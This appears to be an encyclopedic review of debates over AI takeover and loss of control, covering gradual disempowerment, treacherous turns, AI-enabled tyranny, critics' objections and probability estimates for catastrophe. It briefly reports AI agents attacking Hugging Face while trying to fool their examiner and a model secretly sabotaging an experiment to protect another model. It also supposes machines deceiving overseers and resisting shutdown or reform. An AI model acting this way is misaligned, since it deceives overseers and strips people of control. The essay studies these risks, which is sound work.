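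He also describes an ending with a "bang", which is closer to Kasirzadeh's scenario. During a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, a few automated systems fail, their failures disturb others, and the breakdown spreads until nobody can recover from it. But in Christiano's version, some of the systems have learned to seek influence, which the whimper does not require. They behaved well while this was useful and stop once they have more to gain from what follows the collapse, which is a form of the treacherous turn.

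### Where the agency lies

Nobody in Calder sets out to disempower anyone. The haulage firm wants to keep its customers, and the ministers want next year's budget to balance. The AI systems may have goals, but only the narrow ones their owners gave them. The loss of control comes from many human choices, and from the institutions and markets that reward some choices more than others.

Some of these institutions are agents in the minimal sense. A tax office represents its surroundings in its records, has revenue targets and pursues people who don't pay. It might continue to do so without any human officials. A market has no target of its own and is better described as the conditions in which agents compete. So this scenario involves many agents, but none of them needs to aim at making humans lose control.

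This can make the process sound more innocent than it would be. The companies that campaign against the dividend know they are keeping money from other people, even if they don't want to make humanity powerless. A few people might also use the same machines to seize power deliberately, which is a different danger. The claim that nobody plans gradual disempowerment is only about the overall result, and people could still act quite selfishly in bringing it about.

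### Why people might not stop it

For a long time, people might have little reason to object, because the new doctors would be better and the goods cheaper. *What failure looks like* predicts that people will get richer for a while, and that informed observers will disagree about whether things are going well. There may never be a moment when everyone recognizes that something has gone wrong.

Even if everyone saw the danger, they might not act on it, because they could face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that 100 business owners can each save 10 a year by replacing their staff with AI. Each replacement slightly weakens the position of ordinary people, and every owner, as a citizen, would pay 0.2 a year to prevent each one. An owner who replaces her staff gains 10 and loses 0.2, so she goes ahead. But when all 100 owners do this, each gains 10 and loses 20.

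Governments exist partly to solve problems like this. They could tax the replacements or forbid some of them, much as they make factories pay to clean up their waste. But governments also compete with each other. If one country's economy grows by 2% a year and its equally rich neighbour's by 10%, after twenty years the first economy will be less than a quarter the size of the second. Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind in wealth and military strength. A country can fall behind and still be safe, as many small countries beside large ones are. But a government that feared its neighbour would find it hard to choose slower growth.

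Protest might also stop working. Today a government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and such refusals have brought down some governments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that automated security forces could stop unrest before it became a threat. If the police could predict where people were going to gather, they could arrest the organizers the day before and wouldn't need to use violence.

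People therefore have the most power to resist early on, before there is much evidence that they need to. Before AI, a month's strike cost Calder 8% of its yearly revenue, but anyone who called for one over a slightly smaller payroll would have seemed hysterical. Thirty years later, the complaint was obviously justified, but a month's strike cost only 0.4%. The likelihood of this kind of disempowerment depends largely on whether people would take the early signs seriously.

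### Whether well-behaved AI would help

Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough to prevent a gradual loss of control. One might still expect machines that did what people wanted to warn them or help them organize. A citizen of Calder could ask her assistant whether she was losing influence, and an honest assistant would say yes.

One reason is that different systems serve different people. The assistant helps the citizen, but the haulage firm has systems that help it cut its payroll, and the firm can afford more of them. A warning doesn't change the citizen's incentives either. If she owns one of the 100 businesses, an honest assistant will tell her that replacing staff is bad for everyone, but that she will lose money if she alone refuses.

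But the assistant might do more than warn her. The owners would all gain from an agreement to keep their staff, but such agreements are often hard to reach because negotiating them takes time and catching cheats takes effort. AI could greatly reduce both. If 100 assistants could draft a contract overnight and check every month that all the owners were complying, the owners might well keep their staff. This is the strongest reason to doubt that disempowerment would go unopposed. It assumes that most of the people affected have capable assistants and that the state will enforce what they agree.

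Developers could instead build systems that put humanity's long-term interests ahead of their owners' instructions. Such a system at the haulage firm might refuse to plan the payroll cuts. But people would then have to trust its judgment about what is good for humanity, and if it could disobey them whenever it saw fit, they would already have lost some of the power it was meant to protect. The Google model that secretly sabotaged an experiment to protect another model also overrode its instructions for something it apparently treated as more important.

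### Whether dependence is permanent

People depend on many things without losing control of their future. City dwellers would starve without farmers, but farmers don't rule them. Dependence threatens people's control if those they depend on can't be replaced and can refuse to cooperate, or get their way by threatening to.

Skills disappear gradually. Suppose that Calder stops training doctors because the machines are better. If doctors qualify at 25 and retire at 65, then after ten years about three quarters of them are still working, and they could easily start training others again. After forty years none are left. People could still reverse the loss if the machines would teach them. Recovery might take a generation, and many people might die in the meantime, but a disaster that people can undo in a generation isn't an existential catastrophe.

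A permanent loss of control therefore seems to require some opposition to humans regaining it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines that people have delegated their work to machines equivalent to 100 billion employees. By then people have no alternative, and the system as a whole is powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. He adds that almost everyone doing anything in the world, mostly machines, would be against them taking it back.

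It is less clear why the machines would resist reform if none of them wants power. One answer is that their ordinary jobs might require it. If parliament voted to close half of Calder's data centres, the power company's system would go to court over its contracts, the banks' systems would move money abroad, and the army's system would report that the country could no longer defend itself. *What failure looks like* similarly expects millions of systems with simple goals to oppose attempts at reform. Each would be doing what its owner asked, but together they might be as hard to overcome as a conspiracy.

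But the owners could tell their systems to stop. If the systems obeyed, the opposition would come from the owners, and this would be a political struggle among people, who have won and lost many such struggles before. If the systems kept going anyway, they would be resisting human control to protect their goals, as instrumental convergence predicts. The case for a permanent loss of control therefore seems to depend on either owners who never change their minds or machines that no longer obey them. The second possibility returns to the concern about misaligned AI. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive and convincing as an account of how people could reach a position where either of these would be very hard to escape.

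Some people might not mind losing power. Aristocrats lost most of theirs when their countries industrialized, and many of their descendants live better than they did. But those descendants can vote and earn a living like everyone else, and people in Calder would have no such role. Horses fared worse than aristocrats. Farmers had nothing against them but kept far fewer once tractors could do their work. People have property and legal rights that horses lacked, but those protections might not last once the institutions that enforce them no longer needed people. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people need a lot of resources to flourish. If data centres could pay much more than farms for land and electricity, people without wages might be unable to afford food, even though nobody wished them harm.

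### Resistance and the "social singularity"

In August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička published the most detailed criticism of both accounts, *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that the accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks they treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers. In his view, they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down.

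Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which people destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, film and television writers in the United States went on strike and won rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the Luddites were. He imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or their independence to it. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, for instance, might absorb the shock better than the United States because it has stronger protection for workers, so it is far from certain that disempowerment would be global.

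People might even react before the technology arrives, acting on what they expect of AI, whatever it can actually do. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold beyond which AI transforms the world, for example by rapidly improving itself. Jedlička's *social singularity* is a break in the life of society that comes from expecting that threshold. It happens when people's reactions become strong enough to redirect how others develop, use or govern AI. People frightened by a prediction of catastrophe could then prevent the catastrophe.

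Both accounts include conflict, so the charge that they leave it out is too strong. In Kasirzadeh's work, citizens resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Her scenario also has riots and wars, and she describes how society becomes less able to correct itself. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt too, although they expect automated security to contain it. Jedlička can fairly say that resistance fails in both accounts and that neither explains why it would fail every time and everywhere.

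Resistance can reduce the damage from AI or add to it. In the earlier example, AI added 10 points of damage a year, people repaired an eighth of the total, and the damage levelled off at 80. If protests lead to laws that halve the yearly harm, the damage falls towards 40, and the society can survive the blackout. If they lead to street fighting and harsher policing that add 3 points a year, the damage climbs towards 104 and passes 100 after about fourteen years, even without a blackout. Jedlička is right that writers should consider the first possibility, but the second is also possible, as Kasirzadeh's scenario illustrates.

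The best reply in defense of the gradual disempowerment argument is that past resistance succeeded, when it did, because people were needed. The screenwriters won their rules because studios couldn't make films without them. In the Luddites' time, employers still needed workers but could do without the Luddites' particular skills, and the Luddites lost. If AI made almost everyone as easy to replace as the Luddites were, we could learn little about the outcome from the history of successful strikes. Jedlička concedes part of this. He warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they usually have before, and accepts that governments may suppress unrest and emerge stronger.

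But this reply applies only once AI has replaced most people, and Jedlička's mechanisms could start working much earlier. The screenwriters acted while studios still needed them. If enough people do the same while companies and governments still depend on them, they might keep a place for themselves that later generations could defend.

Jedlička defines a social singularity as a reaction strong enough to change the course of AI, but that reaction could make a gradual loss of control either less or more likely. Fear of AI might lead governments to agree on limits. It might also convince each of them that a rival was about to win a race, and lead them to hand over their armies and ministries to machines sooner than they otherwise would have.

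## Danger from the people who use and rely on AI

If a government hands policing over to machines and the machines crush a protest, most people would blame the government. Many critics think that talk of machines taking control hides this human responsibility. They think the danger comes from people who use AI to dominate others, or who rely on it until they can no longer judge things for themselves. Others agree that people are the ones who act, but are more hopeful and think ordinary institutions can keep AI under control.

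Critics often start by objecting to the language used about AI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. A writer at the Internet Governance Project argues that humans decide which tasks AI performs, and that anyone who thinks AI cares about anything other than what people tell it to care about does not understand the technology.

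The July attack on Hugging Face makes this hard to maintain. OpenAI chose the agents' task but not the attack. It may still be responsible, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for sheep the dog killed. One can therefore blame the company and still think its agents had goals of their own.

### Tyranny with obedient machines

The political philosopher Chris Bertram doesn't know how real the threat to human survival is. Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, worries that even if humanity survives, AI will be a means of "endless tyranny". His argument goes roughly like this:

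1. People can resist a government only if they can find one another, argue and make plans.
2. Nearly everything they do now leaves digital records.
3. AI will allow states to analyse those records immediately and arrest people before they can organize.
4. So it may become impossible to remove a tyrannical government.

Bertram fears that even individual acts of courage would fail. Some people in Nazi Germany hid the regime's victims in their homes. Today, people hiding in a basement would change the readings from a building's "smart" devices, and the police could investigate. People also couldn't escape by living off the land, because states now claim all of it.

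This argument assumes almost nothing about machine agency. It requires only that the system reading the meters works well and follows police instructions. Searle could deny that the system has any motives, and Bertram would be just as worried.

One objection is that the system would make too many mistakes, but mistakes protect people only if the government cares about avoiding them. Suppose that 100 of a city's million homes are hiding someone, and the system flags 99% of those homes and 1% of the others. It will flag about 10,100 homes, and only 99 of them will be hiding anyone. That list would be useless to police who needed a warrant for every search, but police who didn't need warrants could search 100 homes a day and finish in under four months. The mistaken searches would also help to frighten everyone else.

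A more serious problem for Bertram is that the arrests still depend on police and soldiers, who might refuse to make them. Bertram also concedes that some of today's leaders will lose power through age or death, and their successors may quarrel. A defender of his view can reply that rulers could watch their own officers as closely as everyone else, and eventually replace them with machines. A tyranny would be most likely to last if machines enforced its rule, but its rulers would then depend on the machines to obey them.

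A permanent tyranny would arguably be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. People could also use AI to cause extinction. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that, whether or not artificial superintelligence escaped control, the fundamental danger is the power it would confer, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have mistakenly dismissed existential risk because they find rogue machines implausible.

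### The distraction charge

Other critics think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace such talk to seven ideologies, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which favours enhancing human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. In the review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite Gebru and Torres among critics who regard the idea of uncontrollable AI as unfounded, or even as a political manoeuvre. Critics would rather people discussed harms such as the monopoly power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

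The charge may simply be that worrying about extinction uses up money and political attention. This claim about priorities could be true even if the risk were real. A city that spent its whole safety budget on earthquakes would neglect house fires, even if the earthquake risk were real. But the critics need evidence that one concern displaces the other. Bareis and colleagues report complaints that proposals such as SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, steered lawmakers towards speculative threats. The critics would also have to show that lawmakers would otherwise have done more about present harms.

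Priorities also depend partly on how likely the catastrophe is. Bareis and colleagues borrow the term "wishful worries" for "problems that it would be nice to have", in contrast to the real agonies of the present. A 10% chance of extinction would not be a wishful worry. Anyone who calls extinction a wishful worry is assuming that the chance is much lower, and has to defend that assumption separately.

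The charge can also be about who is giving the warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article in Prospect, objects that the industry has set the terms of the debate, because a technology dangerous enough to end the world makes its inventors look like geniuses. It argues that the way to answer the warnings is to dispute their framing, not their probabilities. But if Hubinger's figure were right, people would be in danger however he had framed it.

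An insider's motives do matter if their word is the only evidence. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 2% chance that AI will cause extinction. If insiders are 60% likely to give a warning when the danger is real and 20% likely when it isn't, hearing one should raise your estimate to about 6%. If they are 60% likely to warn either way, your estimate should stay at 2%. Bias can therefore make a warning useless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. It also doesn't affect an argument such as Carlsmith's, whose premises anyone can examine.

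Some critics attack the risk claims directly. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism, but it also argues that the evidence from 2023 to 2025 shows no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no intractable lethal misalignment. Citing such evidence is the right way to argue against the risk, but this argument soon became dated. The Hugging Face agents' efforts to fool their examiner look like at least a limited form of strategic awareness, although nothing they did was lethal.

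Bareis and colleagues also criticize the 81 peer-reviewed papers they examined for making many bold claims with little support. Several papers made loss of control depend on machines becoming conscious, and few discussed who owns the infrastructure or how AI fits into society. Their September 2024 search covered only articles in two academic databases, while much of the debate happens in books and blog posts. Their criticism of the weaker literature is fair, but the best arguments for takeover do not require machines to be conscious.

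### Losing the ability to judge

AI might also leave people worse off even if nobody uses it against them. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a Scientific American essay by a researcher at UMass Boston's Applied Ethics Center, argues that the danger is existential in a philosophical sense, because AI can degrade abilities that people consider essential to being human and leave humanity "not dead but diminished". Managers who let software decide whom to hire get less practice at making such decisions and become worse at them. Recommendation programs make people less likely to find things by lucky accident, such as a book nobody would have picked for them. Students who have a chatbot write their essays miss an exercise that taught them to think.

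The essay, which dates from about 2023, dismissed the paperclip scenario partly because AI at the time could not plan through a series of smaller goals. AI can now do this, but the argument about judgement does not depend on it. A program that has no goals and only ranks job applicants can still leave a manager out of practice at judging them.

People have often made this complaint about new technologies. Critics of the telegraph said it delivered news "too fast for the truth", according to Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good*. Most people today can't ride a horse or do long division quickly, and this doesn't seem to harm them. A manager who no longer reads applications may be spending the time on more useful work.

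However, people need judgement to tell whether a machine is doing its job well. A shopkeeper who can't do long division can check one calculator against another, but an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. If its hiring software turns away good people, only someone who can judge applicants is likely to notice.

The Mint article also points out that young employees acquire judgement through routine work. Suppose a bank employs 20 loan officers, who each decide 500 applications a year. Software takes over the 9,500 easy cases, and one experienced officer handles the other 500. When she retires, nobody left at the bank has ever decided on a loan. The bank could have trained juniors on easy cases, but it would have had to pay them for work it didn't need. Airlines pay for similar training, in which pilots practise in simulators for emergencies they may never meet,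 so the loss is avoidable where someone insists on the training. The loss would be most dangerous if it spread to the people who supervise AI, because they would be less able to notice a machine going wrong.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it is an agent that determines its own future. They don't deny that machines will become more capable, but they argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more, and that people can stop a capable machine from getting much of it.

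Writers who fear superintelligence tend to doubt this, so they try to build machines that would use power well. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to withhold power from machines through techniques such as *least privilege*, a computer security rule that gives every user or program access only to what its task requires. If the company in the customer-records example had followed this rule, the language model could not have read the file with the administrator's password, and its willingness to use such a password would have mattered much less. Engineers can also audit systems, make their actions reversible, and add circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a safety limit.

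Narayanan and Kapoor think companies often have good reasons to be cautious. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. They admit that market incentives worked less well for social media, where it is much harder to trace harm to a particular product.

People would operate these controls, so a machine that could talk them into anything would be a serious problem. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A machine that was unusually good at raising money for charity would not refute this prediction, because people often give willingly.

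Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, though research might settle this. Astronomers faced similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, a 10% estimate for nuclear war mostly reflects a future that nobody can know yet. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving a risk low priority because it is speculative. The objection seems right. If a doctor tells a patient that a lump has a 10% chance of being cancer, the lump already is or isn't cancer, but the patient would be foolish to ignore it until she was sure. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research too, and they are cautious about drastic measures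 partly because restricting AI to a few developers would concentrate power.

In response to the paperclip story, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry would fail its early tests, long before anyone put it in charge of anything important. This argument overlooks the harm an AI can do during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were being tested at the time. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking.

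These are large concessions. The original essay argued that the risks came mainly from deployment, so the slow adoption of AI would give people time to adapt. But a hacking agent can attack a company that has never adopted AI. Kapoor and Narayanan regard hacking as unusual because agents can carry it out on their own, and they want defences against each specific danger rather than a general fear of rogue agents.

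They think much of their view has survived. Methods that engineers already knew would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The agents' behaviour also became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which fits the expectation that problems will appear in small forms before large ones. This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agents that people catch will tend to be bad at hiding, whether or not others are better at it.

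AI Futures Project also denies that control is enough without alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, but that extra money would probably achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capabilities if companies and governments invest in it. In 2025 they had argued that staying in control required no drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were writing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are consistent if the change can come in many modest steps, but the later one is less reassuring because institutions may not change in time.

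### Whether rulers could keep control of their machines

If some people use AI to dominate others, humans could still lose control to machines later. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power among a few people as scenarios that can occur together. One could also lead to another.

Suppose a tyrant replaces his officers with AI because officers can plot against him. In doing so, he also removes the people who might have switched off the machines. In a freer country, a misaligned system might have to deceive five separate authorities to take control. If it had a 20% chance of deceiving each, and the chances were independent, it would succeed about 0.03% of the time. In the tyranny, it would have to deceive only the ruler, so its chance would be 20%. Real authorities are not fully independent, since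 one trick might fool several of them, but deceiving all five would still be harder than deceiving one ruler.

A tyrant also has a strong motive to be careful with AI. Someone who fears every rival might ban any machine powerful enough to become one, and his regime could then prevent an AI takeover while taking away everyone's freedom. But he would want the surveillance that Bertram describes, which requires systems that hold a great deal of information about everyone, including him. If he relied on such a system to identify who was loyal, he would have trouble checking its results, especially if he had already arrested the people who might have pointed out its errors.

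In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is and what people would be losing. Without a definition, it is unclear when humanity would lose control under a tyrant whose machines later overthrow him. If it is enough for some human being to have control, humanity loses it when the machines take over. But if people in general must be able to shape their future, humanity had already lost control when the tyranny became secure. The tyrant's subjects might hardly notice the change of rulers, although they would lose the prospect of their ruler eventually dying.

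## How each view estimates and would prevent catastrophe

Some precautions against these dangers conflict with others. For example, government inspectors powerful enough to stop a rogue machine could also serve a tyrant. Which precautions deserve priority depends partly on how likely each kind of catastrophe is, and the views lead to different estimates as well as different remedies.

### Four ways to survive

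Carlsmith's six premises list what would have to go wrong. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask what would have to go right. They begin with two premises that together imply disaster:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Humanity survives if either premise is false. The three philosophers describe two ways for each to fail, which they call *survival stories*:

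- **Technical plateau:** Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** Some of these systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each of the four stories describes a layer of protection that can fail, and a disaster happens only if all four fail.

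They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI rules the world but leaves people largely free in their private lives. They look a few thousand years ahead and count destruction by any means, including weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment, so their estimate has to cover several of the views in this debate at once.

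They see serious problems with every story. A technical plateau is doubtful because so much money and talent goes into AI, and it might not prevent catastrophe, since millions of machines no smarter than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. A ban would require rivals to give up a race that each hopes to win. Machines indifferent to people would leave them alone, which would be enough for alignment, but companies have little use for such machines. If a superintelligence flew off into space without harming anyone, its makers would try to build another that stayed. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because a risk of only 0.1% a year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years.

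### What the four layers add up to

To estimate the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues take the chance that the first layer fails, multiply it by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and continue through all four. If each of these chances is one half, the result is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or 6.25%. They also work out what other people might conclude. The middle columns give the chance that each story comes true if the earlier ones have failed.

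| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, which makes the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's confidence unjustified. More moderate optimists still need considerable confidence. For example, someone who sees an even chance of AI becoming extremely powerful must be 90% confident that alignment or oversight will work to estimate the risk at only 5%.

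It is tempting to fill in these numbers by asking how often each layer would fail on its own, but this gives the wrong answer if the layers tend to fail together. Imagine that the world is equally likely to turn out careful or reckless. In a careful world each layer has a 20% chance of failing, and in a reckless one 80%. Each layer still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is

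½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.206,

more than three times the original 6.25%. The rule for multiplying is the same as before. What has changed is that the failure of one layer is now evidence of a reckless world, so the chance that the second layer fails after the first is 68% instead of 50%, and the later chances are higher still. Technology can link failures too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, they may fail together.

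Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a more specific link. People will probably need AI to supervise AI. If half of the ways oversight could succeed rely on aligned machines, its chance of success drops from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed, and the risk of destruction rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) He then counts a ban as another crude form of oversight, which is also unavailable by this stage, and gets 10.4%. This correction is unnecessary for anyone who already assumed that the machines were misaligned when giving oversight a 50% chance, though it is easy to forget to do that.

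The estimate could also be too high, because people might survive in a way not on the list. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Dung suggests one such way, a world with many superhuman AIs where the aligned ones hold back the rest. He treats the survival-story estimate as an upper bound and uses methods like Carlsmith's for lower bounds. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of success would halve 6.25% to about 3.1%. Grossi notes that if this extra layer were really four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk would fall to about 0.4%. He concludes that there is no sensible way to put a number on stories nobody has thought of.

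Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. If you consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, you may have missed something, but probably not much. But we know from experience why friends miss parties. Nobody has yet lived through the arrival of a superintelligence, so a list of ways to survive one is more likely to be incomplete.

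### Whether conflict would destroy humanity

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) questions whether powerful machines would want to destroy anyone. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AI workers that promote one firm's interests at the expense of others, and so come into conflict with people. Svarc replies that states also plan for the long term, put their own citizens first and quarrel with other people, but it doesn't follow that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. Showing that it would requires a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of a leader willing to use them. Svarc also objects, much as Thorstad does, that a machine can want some power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

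Cappelen and colleagues answer that they meant only to lower people's confidence in alignment, not to prove that it will fail. States leave one another alone partly because they fear retaliation, and people may be unable to deter machines vastly more powerful than themselves. Over thousands of years, states might well cause extinction too. Power may also be more attractive to AI systems if people keep replacing them and taking what they produce.

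The point about retaliation explains why a hostile superintelligence would be hard to stop, but not why it would be hostile. France has nothing to fear from Monaco's army and still leaves Monaco alone. Svarc is therefore right to ask for a mechanism, and anyone who finds the proposed ones weak should assign a higher probability to alignment succeeding. Raising that probability from 50% to 90%, with the other layers at 50% each, cuts the risk from 6.25% to 1.25%. That is a large reduction, but 1.25% is still a high risk of humanity ending.

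### Whether the layers stop slow damage

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) argues that a technical plateau doesn't guarantee safety if the danger builds up gradually, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Fairly ordinary systems could weaken the economy, the state and the army for decades after progress had stopped. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes. Banks gradually lose their resilience, and then a shock exposes how much they depend on one another.

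Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long time horizon answers this objection. If fairly weak AI led to extinction over several hundred years, it would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so there would have been no technical plateau in their sense.

This saves the argument but makes a technical plateau much harder to reach, because scientists must never manage to build a superintelligence and the AI they do build must also be unable to ruin society slowly. Someone who gave the plateau a 50% chance when thinking only of superintelligence might now lower it to 20%, which would raise the overall risk from 6.25% to 10%.

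Alignment and oversight don't fit slow damage well either. In Calder, the invented country where the economy and the state stopped needing people, no machine had the goal of harming humanity, so inspectors looking for that goal would have found nothing to disable. A list of survival stories for Calder would need to add one in which people keep enough influence to change course.

Vredenburgh also wants to count a future in which nearly everyone leads a miserable life as an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI rulers would keep people poor for long. They think the machines would have to do this intentionally, and that machines competing with people for resources would have little reason to stop at poverty. But machines could make people poor without intending to, if doing their jobs priced people out of land and electricity.

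### A remedy for each danger

Kasirzadeh proposes different remedies for the two kinds of risk she distinguishes. For decisive risk, she proposes central control similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict procedures for developers and a coordinated plan for emergencies. A system that could do global damage within days would not leave time for many separate agencies to coordinate a response.

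For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses across the whole banking system. One agency might see a rise in faked recordings and another a rise in attacks on power stations, but neither would know the combination had become dangerous without the other's findings. She would combine this network, which would track the build-up of damage, with central oversight of the most advanced systems.

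Preventing gradual disempowerment requires further measures, because a regulator could find every sector of Calder running well even as its people lost influence. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, disempowerment becomes permanent when people no longer have a realistic way to regain their influence. People can hand work to machines without reaching that point if they keep real decision rights, the option to replace the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For Calder, this might mean continuing to train some doctors and tax officials, keeping human soldiers, and giving every citizen a share in the AI companies. Such measures cost money every year and may seem pointless for decades.

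A natural way to prevent a machine revolt is to give machines a reason to keep the peace, for instance through property rights. The remedies for human tyranny are mostly old ones, such as courts, elections and limits on what the police may know. Central control of the most advanced AI would do little against the tyranny Bertram fears, since much simpler systems could sustain it.

### Whether central control invites tyranny

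Central control could even make tyranny more likely, depending on whether the central authority has a superintelligence itself. An inspectorate that only stops others from building one has fairly limited power, but a government or company with the only one in the world has far more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that whoever controlled such a system could escape political checks. Even an engineer might manage a "snap coup" by building a secret way into it.

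The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from having these weapons but recognizes five states that already had them. Those states could use AI every day to govern their own citizens, which they can't easily do with nuclear weapons.

Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of losing control of a machine that then destroys humanity. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If one authority took over the work and everyone else stopped, this would fall to 2%. But if there is a 10% chance that the authority would use its machine to make its own rule permanent, the total risk of extinction or tyranny is about 12%, so central control is still safer. If the chance of tyranny is above about 17%, the ten developers are safer, provided they can keep one another from seizing power. Someone who thinks tyranny is much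 less bad than extinction would accept a higher chance of it.

A ban would avoid this dilemma, since nobody would have the machine. Governments could enforce much of it by tracking the scarce, specialized chips that large AI models need, without reading anyone's messages. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that rulers might agree to a ban because powerful AI threatened their own position. Such a ban could help bad governments stay in power even if it protected humanity from machines.

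Requiring several independent bodies to approve everything the central authority does would make abuse harder. It would also slow the authority down in an emergency, and the need for speed was the main reason to create it. A reasonable compromise is to let the authority halt an AI system immediately without approval but require wider agreement before it can build or use one. Halting a system could still do harm if hospitals and power stations had come to depend on it, so the compromise works best with back-up staff, which protection against gradual disempowerment also requires.

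### Other conflicts between remedies

Preventing an AI accident can make a worse one more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system that would have destroyed a small city if a safety device had not stopped it. Since the city is unharmed, nobody restricts AI, and some years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They recommend *accident leveraging*, being ready to use an accident or near miss to secure a ban on research that could lead to worse, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They think this may favour making companies pay for the harm they cause over requiring a licence beforehand, because licences prevent more of the accidents that could prompt a ban.

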